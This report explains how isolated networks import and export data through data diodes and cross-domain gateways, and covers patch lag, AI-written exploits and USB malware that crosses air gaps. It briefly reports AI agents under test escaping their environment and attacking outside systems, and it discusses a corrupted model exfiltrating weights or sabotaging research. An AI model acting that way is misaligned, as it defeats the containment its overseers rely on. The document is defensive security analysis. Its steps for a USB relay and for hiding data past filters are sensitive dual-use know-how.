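Almost every isolated network needs data from outside, such as documents, software updates and, at an AI company, training data. Most also have to send data out. Staff can carry the data by hand, or the organisation can install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction. The organisation can also use a cross-domain solution, a gateway that inspects data and passes on only what its rules allow. All of these make an attack harder, but none can reliably catch a malicious file that looks like an ordinary one.

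### Carrying files by hand

Someone who needs a file from the internet typically downloads it on an ordinary computer, copies it to a USB drive or disc, and takes it to a scanning station. The station is a separate computer that checks the file for known malware and for file types the organisation prohibits. If the file passes, an authorised person approves the transfer and somebody carries the file to the isolated network, ideally on a fresh drive.

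Logiq, a security company that sells transfer systems, argues that a controlled process must define what information may move, who can request a transfer, what checks it needs, who can approve it and how staff record it. Without these steps, a transfer is someone carrying data on a USB stick with no agreed controls.

A drive connects two networks only briefly, so an attacker cannot use it to watch the isolated network and adjust the attack in real time. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, warns in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) that a drive still bridges the air gap. Without content filtering, detailed records and checks on where a file came from, it may give an attacker a foothold. Malware has crossed air gaps on USB drives, and a scanner that looks for known malware will miss new malware. A drive can also carry stolen data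 out.

### How a data diode enforces one direction

Optical network equipment normally uses two glass fibres, one for each direction. Each device has a light source that sends data down one fibre and a sensor that receives data from the other. To make a diode, an engineer leaves out one fibre, so the receiving machine can detect light from the sender but cannot send any back. Even an attacker who takes complete control of the receiving machine cannot reply through the diode, because no software can replace the missing fibre.

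*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes a one-way link built from standard parts. A security officer could look at the cables and confirm that data could travel in only one direction. A firewall is much harder to check, because software enforces its rules and an attacker who finds a flaw in the software may be able to change them. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a similar link during work on arms control. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, the link's inventor wanted people on both classified and unclassified systems to have access to the same unclassified monitoring data.

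Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a working data diode from about $70 of parts, while some commercial products cost more than $100,000. Buyers of the expensive ones are presumably paying for software, support and security certificates. Governments often insist on certified products. New Zealand's rules, in GCSB's *19.4. Diodes*, require a "high assurance" diode for a one-way gateway to any network classified Confidential or above, even if the other network has the same classification.

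A data diode is still a network connection, so a network that has one is not strictly air-gapped. Officials and engineers often call it air-gapped anyway because nothing can travel in the blocked direction.

### Imitating the missing replies

Most network software needs replies. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and file transfers, two computers exchange setup messages before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the receiver's setup messages and acknowledgements, so an ordinary transfer cannot start.

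Engineers solve this with a helper computer, or proxy, on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control networks, describes the sequence:

1. The sending computer opens a normal TCP connection to the proxy on its own side.
2. That proxy returns the greetings and acknowledgements that the real destination would have sent.
3. It repackages the data in a form that needs no reply and sends it through the diode.
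4. The proxy on the far side unpacks the data and opens a second, separate TCP connection to the real destination.

The sending computer therefore receives an acknowledgement when its data reaches the first proxy. The data may still get lost in the diode, and the sending computer will receive no sign of the loss.

### When a packet is lost

Networks divide data into small units called packets. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode to find out why some packets went missing. In their Linux tests, 99.99 percent of the losses occurred because the receiving program processed packets too slowly, so its temporary storage filled up and the computer discarded those that didn't fit. The fibre was almost never the cause.

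Netcat is a common tool with no protection against lost packets, and only about 94 percent of the one-gigabit (125-megabyte) transfers made with it arrived intact. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take eight million such transfers, and at that rate nearly half a million would arrive damaged.

The receiver cannot request another copy, so the sender has to include spare data from the start. One method is to send everything twice. Story and den Besten found that lost packets tend to come in clusters, so a repeat sent immediately after the original could be lost too. Their program, pydiode, sends 100 packets and then repeats them, which protects against the loss of up to 100 in a row. Other programs use error-correcting codes, which add a smaller amount of calculated data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets.

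If the spare data isn't enough to repair a file, the receiver can at least detect the damage. At the end of a transfer, pydiode sends a digital fingerprint of the whole file so the receiver can check its copy. Stevens gave every file and email a serial number so a program on the receiving side could list any that were missing or corrupted. A person had to carry that list back to the sending side and request those items again.

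### Which way the diode points

An inward diode lets data enter the isolated network but not leave. This suits an organisation with secrets to protect, because an intruder's program cannot send them out through the diode. However, the diode does not block malicious files from entering, and these can destroy data or corrupt an AI model without sending anything back.

An outward diode protects machinery from interference. The operators of Australia's OPAL research reactor use one to send readings from the reactor's control system to scientists running experiments nearby, as Gleeson and Donovan explain in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*. Nobody on the scientists' network can send commands back through it. But an outward diode doesn't keep data secret, so an intruder on an AI company's network could use one to send out the weights.

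Gleeson and Donovan also showed that a diode controls traffic only on the link where it is installed, so an attacker who gets into the network another way can send data out through a diode that allows outbound traffic.

Many organisations need traffic in both directions, so they install two diodes, one pointing each way. This restores a two-way path, but one that is harder to misuse than a normal connection. GCSB notes that separate paths make it much harder for an attacker to break in and remove data along the same route, and advises agencies to watch for sudden changes in traffic volume. The security consultancy NCC Group says in *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) that such a pair also needs strong filtering and content checks. A cross-domain solution provides these.

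### How a cross-domain solution checks a file

A cross-domain solution blocks everything by default. ASD describes a series of checks a file must pass before it can cross, though the exact order and equipment vary.

The gateway first ends the incoming network connection and extracts the file, so that an attack hidden in the network traffic itself does not reach the other side. It then checks the file against a detailed description of what that type of file should contain. For example, a weather report might have to consist of a date, a place and a temperature within a plausible range. Simple, fixed formats are the easiest to check because they leave little room for anything unexpected.

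Documents and images are more difficult. The gateway can take such a file apart, discard anything that does not belong in the format, and build a clean copy. It can also convert the file to a simpler format. Turning a text document into a plain image, for example, keeps the words but removes any program hidden in the original. This can neutralise even a previously unknown attack, because the gateway does not need to recognise an attack to remove it. Each file inside an archive or another document needs the same treatment.

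The gateway also checks classification labels on outgoing data and may search it for forbidden words. Some organisations require a knowledgeable person to approve each release. Finally, the gateway records what it did and passes the new file on, often through a diode.

Another type of gateway shows someone on a secret network a picture of a desktop on a less secret one and sends their keystrokes and mouse movements back, without transferring any files. Burhan Adam, a Pentagon official, says in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2024) that these "access" solutions are the most widely deployed kind. They can replace the second computer that people on isolated networks often need, but ASD warns that a user may type a secret into the wrong window.

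### What the filters miss

There are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside an innocent-looking file. For instance, an insider could hide a message in tiny changes to the colours of a photograph, and a colleague who knew the method could read it. ASD thinks a gateway handling complex files can reduce how much data leaks this way but is unlikely to stop it entirely. A filter for forbidden words will not stop someone who is trying to get around it.

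ASD warns that human reviewers are also unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as files become longer or more frequent. For example, a reviewer who can judge whether a report should be released cannot see a message hidden in an image by changing the last digit of each pixel's value.

Rebuilding a file also removes only attacks that depend on its format. It works poorly for software because a gateway can't strip out a program's instructions without breaking the program. The organisation has to rely instead on the supplier's digital signature, tests, or reading the code.

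### Raise the Bar

In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to the office's public page, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy is meant to cover all cross-domain products that protect US classified information, as well as those for export. The office updates the requirements each year, according to Adam, but keeps the details on restricted government websites. An AI company without government access would have trouble finding out exactly what the requirements are.

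Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* says that all data moving to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a link whose hardware allows traffic in only one direction. The company's *new rules for sharing data with high threat networks* adds that hardware must also do some of the filtering, and that software controls alone are no longer enough. Owl sells data diodes, so it benefits from these requirements, but its description fits the general trend away from trusting software at the network boundary.

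In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to examine each flow of data from start to finish and choose controls to suit it, and to stop thinking of a cross-domain solution as a single box that removes risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre is phasing out its older designs for importing and exporting data, and that it cites AI tools for finding software flaws as one reason.

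### Prices and approval times

According to Adam, developing a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. He advises agencies to buy an existing one if they can, or pay to modify it. A certified laboratory must test any modification. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports that its X-ARBITOR gateway went through months of such tests before it was added to the list of approved products.

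After buying an approved product, the agency has to document the gateway's design, test it where it will operate and get permission to connect it. It then needs to install updates regularly and renew the accreditation every year. Public figures for how long this takes are hard to find, as are official prices for ready-made gateways. ASD says only that gateways are likely to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size, partly because they need cleared staff, specialist administrators and a secure supply chain.

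US officials are pushing agencies to share centrally run gateways to reduce these costs. But a gateway that serves many networks and file types is more complicated and gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw.

### Evidence of failure

There is little public evidence on how often these gateways fail, and their owners have few reasons to disclose a flaw. ASD lists the likely causes, including administrators who misconfigure a gateway or don't update it and suppliers who make design mistakes, but it doesn't give cases.

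The evidence about ordinary network security products is better. NCC Group points out that Juniper, Fortinet and Cisco all disclosed serious flaws within a few months in 2015 and 2016. NCC Group was selling a data diode, but the flaws were real. They show why a government might want hardware to enforce the direction of traffic, but not how secure approved cross-domain solutions are.

### Importing a petabyte

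Transfer speed becomes a serious limit when an AI company wants to bring in training data. A diode running at one gigabit per second would take about 93 days of continuous transfer to carry one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits).

| Data | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 60 terabytes (about 15 trillion tokens of text) | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
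| 1 petabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries no redundant data. Sending everything twice would double them. Without administrator privileges on Linux, Story and den Besten's simplest program was fully reliable only when they limited it to about half a gigabit per second. At that speed, a petabyte would take about 185 days. Error-correcting codes would waste much less of the link's capacity.

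Diodes with high security ratings may be slower. The defence company BAE Systems sells models at all three speeds in the table, but according to its datasheet, only the two slower ones have the top international certificate and a place on the US approved list. The datasheet dates from before the NSA's current office took over approvals, so this may have changed. A company could also run ten slower diodes side by side to move data faster.

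Carrying data in on drives could be faster than sending it through a single diode. A petabyte fits on 50 drives of 20 terabytes each. At 250 megabytes per second, one drive takes about 22 hours to read, so ten scanning stations could read all 50 in under five days. Someone would then have to copy the data onto the isolated network, and the company would have 50 drives to track.

### The staging area in the draft SL5 standard

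Checking the data may take longer than moving it. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, automated tools would screen all outside data in a staging area physically separate from the isolated network. They would check text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for training data and other high-risk material. Data that passes could then move to the isolated network, and the rest would be quarantined.

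Reviewing everything in quarantine could take a lot of work. If a company imports one billion documents and the tools flag one in a thousand, reviewing all one million flagged documents at a minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. Reviewing a sample, which the draft also allows, would be much quicker, but the company would have to discard the rest of the flagged documents or accept more risk.

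The larger problem is that a document the tools wrongly clear could enter the training data without anyone reading it. The draft's overview mentions both automated detection and human review for outside data, but the detailed rules require review only when the tools flag something, fail to process it or give an unclear result. Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

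The methods that make documents safe to import offer little protection against text that corrupts a model. Converting a web page to plain text removes a hidden program but keeps the sentences, which may be what corrupts the model. An inward diode between the staging area and the isolated network would stop a corrupted model from sending its weights back by that route, but the model could still sabotage the company's research.

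## How far behind do isolated systems fall on security updates?

Patch lag is the time between when a security update is released and when it is installed on a particular system. An isolated network that imports updates once a month will run about a month behind, and auditors have found flaws on classified American networks that had been public for years. Isolation keeps outsiders from reaching these flaws, as operators often point out, but only until malware or an intruder gets onto the network. AI models can now turn a published fix into a working attack within hours.

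### Why updates arrive late

An ordinary office computer finds, downloads and installs most of its updates automatically. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, a study of healthcare organisations, divides the work into detecting, retrieving, assessing, installing and verifying updates. Behind an air gap, people must do most of this work by hand. They check that the update comes from the supplier and bring it in like any other file. Then they test it on a spare machine, install it and confirm that it worked.

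If staff carry updates to an isolated system every 30 days and then test them for 14, an update waits up to 30 days for the next transfer, and 15 on average. With testing, the lag averages 29 days and can reach 44. If an update fails its test and the supplier has to correct it, the lag can easily double.

Factories and power stations must also wait until they can stop their machines. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025), a paper on industrial control systems, attributes slow and uneven patching to long gaps between maintenance periods, the need for suppliers' approval and the variety of equipment. If a plant stops for maintenance twice a year, an update ready to install will wait another three months on average.

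Connected networks are often slow to update too. An update for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's machines, according to research cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and software flaws. A well-run isolated network could therefore be more up to date than a badly run connected one.

### What auditors have found

Nobody seems to have published an average patch lag for isolated networks. The best public evidence is the Defense Department Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018). Auditors visited five of the 104 sites that held technical data on American missile defences, all of it on classified networks. They compared scans from different months to see which known flaws remained.

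Three of the five sites had not consistently fixed their flaws. One organisation's rules allowed seven days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix serious ones, but in April 2018 the auditors found critical flaws still open from 2016, 2013 and 1990. In another case, an official alert set a deadline of 6 June 2017 for administrators to fix a flaw or at least schedule the work. They had done neither 13 months later.

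An air gap can explain why updates are weeks late, but not years late. Administrators could not explain why their repair plans omitted many of the flaws, which suggests neglect. The other two sites had fixed everything that mattered or scheduled the repairs, so a classified network can keep up with updates. Because the auditors did not choose the sites at random, their findings can't show how common the problem is.

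The problem persists. *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (2026), from the same inspector general's office under the department's new name, draws on 12 reports published between March 2019 and May 2026. The reports made 41 recommendations on finding and patching flaws, six of which remain open. They cover unclassified networks as well as classified ones.

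### The TSMC outbreak of August 2018

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, lost days of production to a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 17 months earlier. On 3 August 2018, staff at one of its Taiwanese factories installed a new machine that arrived with malicious software on it. They should have scanned the machine on an isolated system first, but they connected it directly to the company's private network, according to the Taipei Times (2018).

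The malware was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that had infected more than 200,000 users around the world the year before. WannaCry copied itself from one computer to the next through a flaw in Windows network file sharing, without anyone opening a file. NetSec.News' *Recent WannaCry Attack on Chip Manufacturer Expected to Cost $170 Million* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 and quotes TSMC's admission that the affected factory tools and material-handling systems ran Windows 7 without the fix.

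The worm spread between TSMC's factories. Security Affairs reported that more than 10,000 machines were infected, a figure that does not appear in the company's statement (TSMC, 2018). TSMC received no ransom demand and found none of its data encrypted, but the infected tools stopped working. The company reported that it had recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August and expected to recover the rest the next day.

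Published figures for the cost vary because they measure different things. TSMC first expected the outbreak to reduce its third-quarter revenue by 3 percent, or about $256 million, and a day later lowered the estimate to 2 percent, or about $170 million. Much of that was revenue from delayed shipments, which TSMC expected to recover the next quarter. In its annual report, the company gave the final loss as NT$2,596 million, or $85 million.

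TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the outbreak "purely our negligence", according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. He said patching was hard because it needed the equipment suppliers' cooperation and could only happen while a machine was not running. TSMC was earning roughly $92 million a day, so stopping every factory for even one day would have been expensive. It could have patched machines in turn during maintenance, though that would have taken longer.

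A full air gap would not have helped, because the worm came in with equipment that staff connected themselves. One infected machine cost TSMC so much because it could reach thousands of others with the same flaw. Engineers call a network "flat" when its machines can contact one another freely. TSMC had firewalls but acknowledged that they failed to stop the worm. Afterwards it introduced an automated system to block unprotected machines from joining the network, and strengthened the barriers between tools and between factories.

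### Does a flaw matter if nobody can reach it?

Leaving some flaws unpatched can be reasonable, because an attacker has to get data to the faulty program to use them. A bug in a web browser does little harm on a computer that never opens an outside page. Updates can also break a working system, or bring in malicious code if an attacker has tampered with them at the supplier.

The case is much weaker for programs that handle imported files, such as document readers and virus scanners, because they regularly receive outside data. It also fails for flaws that let one machine attack another or let an ordinary user become an administrator. An intruder needs these flaws after getting in on a USB drive or a new machine, and a dishonest employee can use them too.

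Unpatched flaws also make it easier to plan an attack on a network the attacker cannot see. A flaw that has gone unpatched for years is likely to be there when the malware arrives, and the attacker can practise on the same old software. Prompt patching removes that advantage, but it can't stop an attacker who exploits flaws unknown to the supplier, as the makers of Stuxnet did.

At an AI company, the intruder might be one of its own models. Lbath and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. They then attacked several systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A model running inside an isolated network can already reach the flaws on neighbouring machines.

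### From published fix to working attack

A skilled attacker can compare a security update with the version it replaces, find the flaw it fixes, and write an attack, or exploit, for machines that have not installed the update. Researchers call a publicly known flaw of this kind an "N-day". Writing the exploit could take an expert weeks, which gave networks that were slow to update some protection.

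AI models can now do much of this work alone. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the fixes for 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent studied the code, wrote a program to trigger the flaw and ran it on an unpatched virtual machine, revising it until the machine crashed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it succeeded on 56 of the flaws in a single round. Each success took about 12 minutes and cost $2.50 on average. A crash proves the flaw is real, but an attacker must do more to take control of the machine.

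In Xiao, Abbott and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could write exploits for known flaws. The model produced exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. Microsoft had rated exploitation unlikely or "less likely" for 14 of the flaws, so an isolated network that imports only the updates marked urgent could miss some that matter. SecurityWeek instead reports 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows, and notes that an attacker still has other work to do, such as finding targets.

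Anthropic restricted access to that model, but this delayed wider access to similar capabilities by only a few months. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14 percent.

Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw concerned and found it before the patch was public.

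The evidence from real attacks is less clear. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026 and showed no sign of falling. Google's threat analysts, however, found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. In November, Riley reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) on a case that needed no human involvement. CISA's list includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it would probably miss many inside isolated networks.

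A 29-day lag was already long compared with two to five days. AI makes it more dangerous because attackers can now quickly write exploits for flaws that were once too much trouble. If an attacker needs 14 days to write an exploit, a network with monthly transfers is exposed for an average of 15 days before it is patched. If the attacker needs a few hours, the network is exposed for almost all of the 29 days. The attacker still has to get the exploit across the air gap in that time, which is harder than sending it over the internet.

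There are also many more updates to carry across. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. About 16,000 flaws become public during a 29-day lag at October's rate, compared with about 4,000 at January's. A network whose software accounts for 1 percent of these flaws would have about 160 to deal with at any time, up from 40. Lbath and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase is due to AI, because few entries list the tool that found the flaw.

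### Shortening the lag

More frequent transfers and shorter tests both reduce the lag, and a network needs both to get it below a week:

| Transfers | Testing time | Average lag | Worst lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 14 days | 29 days | 44 days |
| Every 7 days | 14 days | 17.5 days | 21 days |
| Every 30 days | 2 days | 17 days | 32 days |
| Every 7 days | 2 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
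| Every day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days |

These figures assume that every machine installs an update as soon as testing ends. That is more realistic with a local mirror, a server inside the isolated network that holds copies of suppliers' updates. Staff import each update once, and the other machines then fetch it automatically. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which half of the vulnerable machines were patched within 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that patch slowly, recommends setting a target time for critical updates to reach every affected machine and measuring progress towards it.

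Suppliers can digitally sign bundles of updates, and the isolated network checks the signature before installing anything. This check detects any change made during the transfer, but it gives no protection if an attacker altered the update before the supplier signed it.

Removing unneeded programs reduces the number of updates and flaws. In research that Lbath and colleagues reviewed, cutting unused parts out of the Linux kernel removed 50 to 85 percent of the code open to attack.

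Where many machines are identical, staff can build and test one up-to-date copy of the whole system, called an image, and use it to replace the software on every machine. This also removes most malware on the disks, though not malware in the firmware. This method suits a data centre full of similar servers much better than a factory where each supplier has to approve changes to its own equipment.

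An AI company could also use its own models to find and fix flaws inside the isolated network, without waiting for a supplier. Lbath and colleagues found that three software vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI. People would still need to review the changes, because AI-written patches sometimes introduce new flaws.

Some machines will never get updates, and the usual advice is to isolate them from the rest of the network. Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured how well isolation works. The evidence is better for barriers inside a network. After Google Chrome began running different websites in separate compartments, reports of one type of flaw that let a site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months.

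## How has malware crossed air gaps on USB drives?

In 2008 a computer worm called Agent.btz reached the US military's classified networks on USB drives that troops carried in. Security companies have since described many programs built to cross air gaps the same way, the latest in 2026. There is good evidence of how such malware can reach an isolated computer, but in most cases nobody has shown that it brought files back out.

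### Agent.btz and the ban on drives

Agent.btz was a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that copied itself between USB drives and computers. A Windows feature called autorun started programs on a drive as soon as someone plugged it in, so the worm could spread without anyone opening a file. If a soldier used the same drive on an ordinary office computer and then on a classified one, the worm could infect the classified computer. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) explains that some versions could also search a computer for data and open a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to send commands and collect files. The security company Symantec had given SillyFDC its lowest risk rating in 2007.

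William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, gave the official account in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm then entered a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in that region. According to Lynn, it spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems and made it possible to transfer data from them to servers under foreign control.

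Some people who had worked on the clean-up doubted this. One officer told Shachtman that months of forensic work had never made the origin clear. Russian hackers had used the code before, the officer said, "but who knows?" When Shachtman asked why a spy agency would choose such a feeble tool, Lynn agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat and said that this was the point, because if something so simple could get in, the military needed a new approach. He maintained that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but would not discuss the evidence. Lynn may have seen intelligence that the officers had not, but the public has only his word that the worm was tied to a foreign service.

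Both sides agree that the worm reached classified networks, but that does not prove any data came out. SIPRNet and JWICS have very little connection to the public internet, so an attacker would have had trouble using a back door there, or even finding out that one existed. Data might have left on a drive that someone later plugged into an online computer. An officer who took part in the operation said it was unclear how much information the worm had collected, whether it got out and who received it.

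The clean-up, known as Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers the military had on its network and how they were set up, and waited over a month for an answer. The Pentagon banned USB drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010. It also made security updates and training mandatory, and sped up the installation of software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Military leaders were already considering a single command for computer defence and attack, and the worm hastened the creation of Cyber Command.

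Shachtman does not say how much the ban disrupted military operations. A later case at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada shows some of the work that depended on drives. Crews of Predator and Reaper drones used them to load map updates and to move mission videos between computers, according to eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware*. Creech was one of a few bases still allowed to use drives after the military restricted them again, this time because of the WikiLeaks disclosures. A unit without drives would have needed another way to get new maps onto computers with no network link.

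In September 2011 the Air Force found malware on portable hard drives at Creech Air Force Base and on a stand-alone network that supported the base's missions. The malware was designed to steal login details. The Air Force said in a statement, printed in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, that the drives were approved for moving information between systems and that flying was not affected. eWeek reported that computers kept getting reinfected, apparently from the drives. Commanders then ordered drone units at other bases to stop using removable drives. Neither account shows that any stolen login details left the base.

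### Seventeen toolkits in fifteen years

Agent.btz was a general-purpose worm that happened to reach isolated networks, but other malware is designed for them. In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), the Slovak security company ESET counted 17 known toolkits of this kind over 15 years. It included only malware that could covertly pass information, in at least one direction, between an isolated computer and the malware's operators without a network connection.

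All 17 toolkits used USB drives, targeted Windows and were built for espionage. ESET also concluded that only "APT groups", which are skilled, persistent teams of hackers that usually work for a government, had developed such toolkits. Its explanation was that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one.

The finding about espionage partly follows from how ESET chose its cases. A program that only destroys things could cross an air gap and still not qualify, because it has no need to send information back. ESET acknowledges that some of the spying came with "a side of sabotage". Stuxnet, for example, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant. The finding about USB drives is more informative, because a toolkit that used radio or sound to cross the gap would also have qualified.

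ESET could count only publicly described malware. Security companies discover a lot of malware when customers' computers report suspicious files over the internet, which an isolated computer cannot do. The toolkits that worked best are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count. It also leaves out worms that arrive by accident and send nothing back, like the one that stopped TSMC's factories, as well as employees who copy files on purpose.

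The absence of toolkits for other operating systems probably reflects the spies' targets. They wanted documents, which government offices mostly write on Windows computers. An AI company would therefore be unwise to assume that its servers are safe because they run Linux.

Even for well-studied toolkits, the evidence of theft is often incomplete. Ramsay gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files into a hidden folder and could spread by attaching itself to programs on removable drives. But according to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, the security company ESET never found the part that sent the files out, or worked out how the operators retrieved them from isolated machines. Trend Micro, another security company, makes a stronger claim about USBferry, which a group called Tropic Trooper aimed at the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries. It says USBferry steals critical data through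 USB storage.

### How a drive carries orders in and files out

An isolated computer cannot contact the attackers, but an internet-connected computer in the same building can. If staff carry a drive between the two, malware on both machines can use it to pass messages. ESET's 2024 report on GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, describes one such relay:

1. Malware on a connected computer copies itself to a USB drive when someone plugs one in.
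2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what looks like a folder. It is really a program, which installs the malware.
3. The malware records details of the isolated computer, such as its users and installed software, in a hidden file on the drive.
4. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends those details to the attackers' server. The server replies with more programs, which the malware hides on the drive.
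5. On the drive's next visit, the isolated computer runs the new programs. Nobody has to click on anything this time.
6. Stolen files travel out on the drive, and the connected computer sends them to the attackers.

Staff carry the drive as part of their normal work and need not know anything is wrong. The relay is slow. On the first round trip, the attackers learn only what kind of computer they have reached. They use that knowledge to choose which files to take, and the second trip brings back the first of them. If someone carries the drive across and back once a week, the attackers wait about two weeks for those files, and another week each time they want to change their instructions.

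### What GoldenJackal took

ESET found GoldenJackal's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. In the 2019 attack, ESET saw one program that delivered new software to isolated computers and another, on a connected computer, that took files from USB drives and sent them to the attackers.

ESET did not see how the attack began, the worm that first copied the malware to drives, or the part that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. It inferred that both parts existed because the rest of the malware would make little sense without them, and because the group used a similar worm elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it makes theft from an isolated computer probable, not directly observed.

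TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that hackers stole information from the isolated systems of different European governments on at least three occasions. But ESET's report describes only one European government victim, a national organisation in an unidentified EU country, which GoldenJackal attacked repeatedly between May 2022 and March 2024.

The group used a new toolkit there and divided the work among several computers. Some collected files, others passed them around the internal network, and others sent them out through Google Drive or Outlook email. One program discarded emails from a long list of uninteresting senders, including many newsletters. The list suggests that the attackers had been reading the organisation's mail for some time.

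Two of the new programs waited for someone to plug in a USB drive and then copied documents from it. This can expose an isolated network's files even if no malware enters the network. If an employee carries a document out on a clean drive for a legitimate reason and then plugs the drive into an infected office computer, the attackers get the document.

These tools were made to steal documents. One ignored files over 20 megabytes unless their names contained a word such as "pass", "login" or "key". An AI model's weights might fill a terabyte, 50,000 times that limit. The attackers could easily raise the limit, but they would still need someone to carry drives with enough free space, and a terabyte of hidden files is much easier to notice than a few reports.

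ESET does not attribute GoldenJackal to a country, though it found what it considers weak evidence that some of the developers speak Russian.

### Ruby Jumper and other recent malware

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a toolkit that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. Zscaler calls the campaign Ruby Jumper and attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by the North Korean government. The attack starts when someone opens a disguised shortcut file on an internet-connected computer. While the malware installs itself, the victim sees an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

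One program, THUMBSBD, uses drives as a two-way relay much like GoldenJackal's. It can address a command to a particular computer, so a drive can pass through other machines first. A second program, VIRUSTASK, infects new computers. It hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which start the malware when someone clicks on them. The toolkit includes its own copy of the programming language Ruby, so it does not depend on what the isolated computer has installed.

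Park shows that the toolkit was designed to carry files out of isolated computers, but does not report a theft from any particular one. The evidence about how it spreads is also incomplete, because the file that should contain the malware for new victims was empty when the toolkit first created it. Park thinks the operators fill it in later, by hand or by sending a command.

Other groups still write USB worms. In August 2025, IBM's researchers found SnakeDisk, which they attribute to a group aligned with China. According to Mühr and Chung's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, it runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand. A computer with no internet connection might fail that check, so SnakeDisk may be unable to cross an air gap, but it is evidence that USB drives remain a popular way to spread malware.

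### The Japanese army's drives

Malware can get behind an air gap even if it was not designed to. In June 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported, from internal army documents, that the Ground Self-Defense Force had used fake USB drives containing malware on a secure network for nearly a year. The army had received the drives in March 2024 during earthquake relief work, according to Newsweek's summary of Nikkei's findings, *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026). Six of the eight drives carried the malware. Staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

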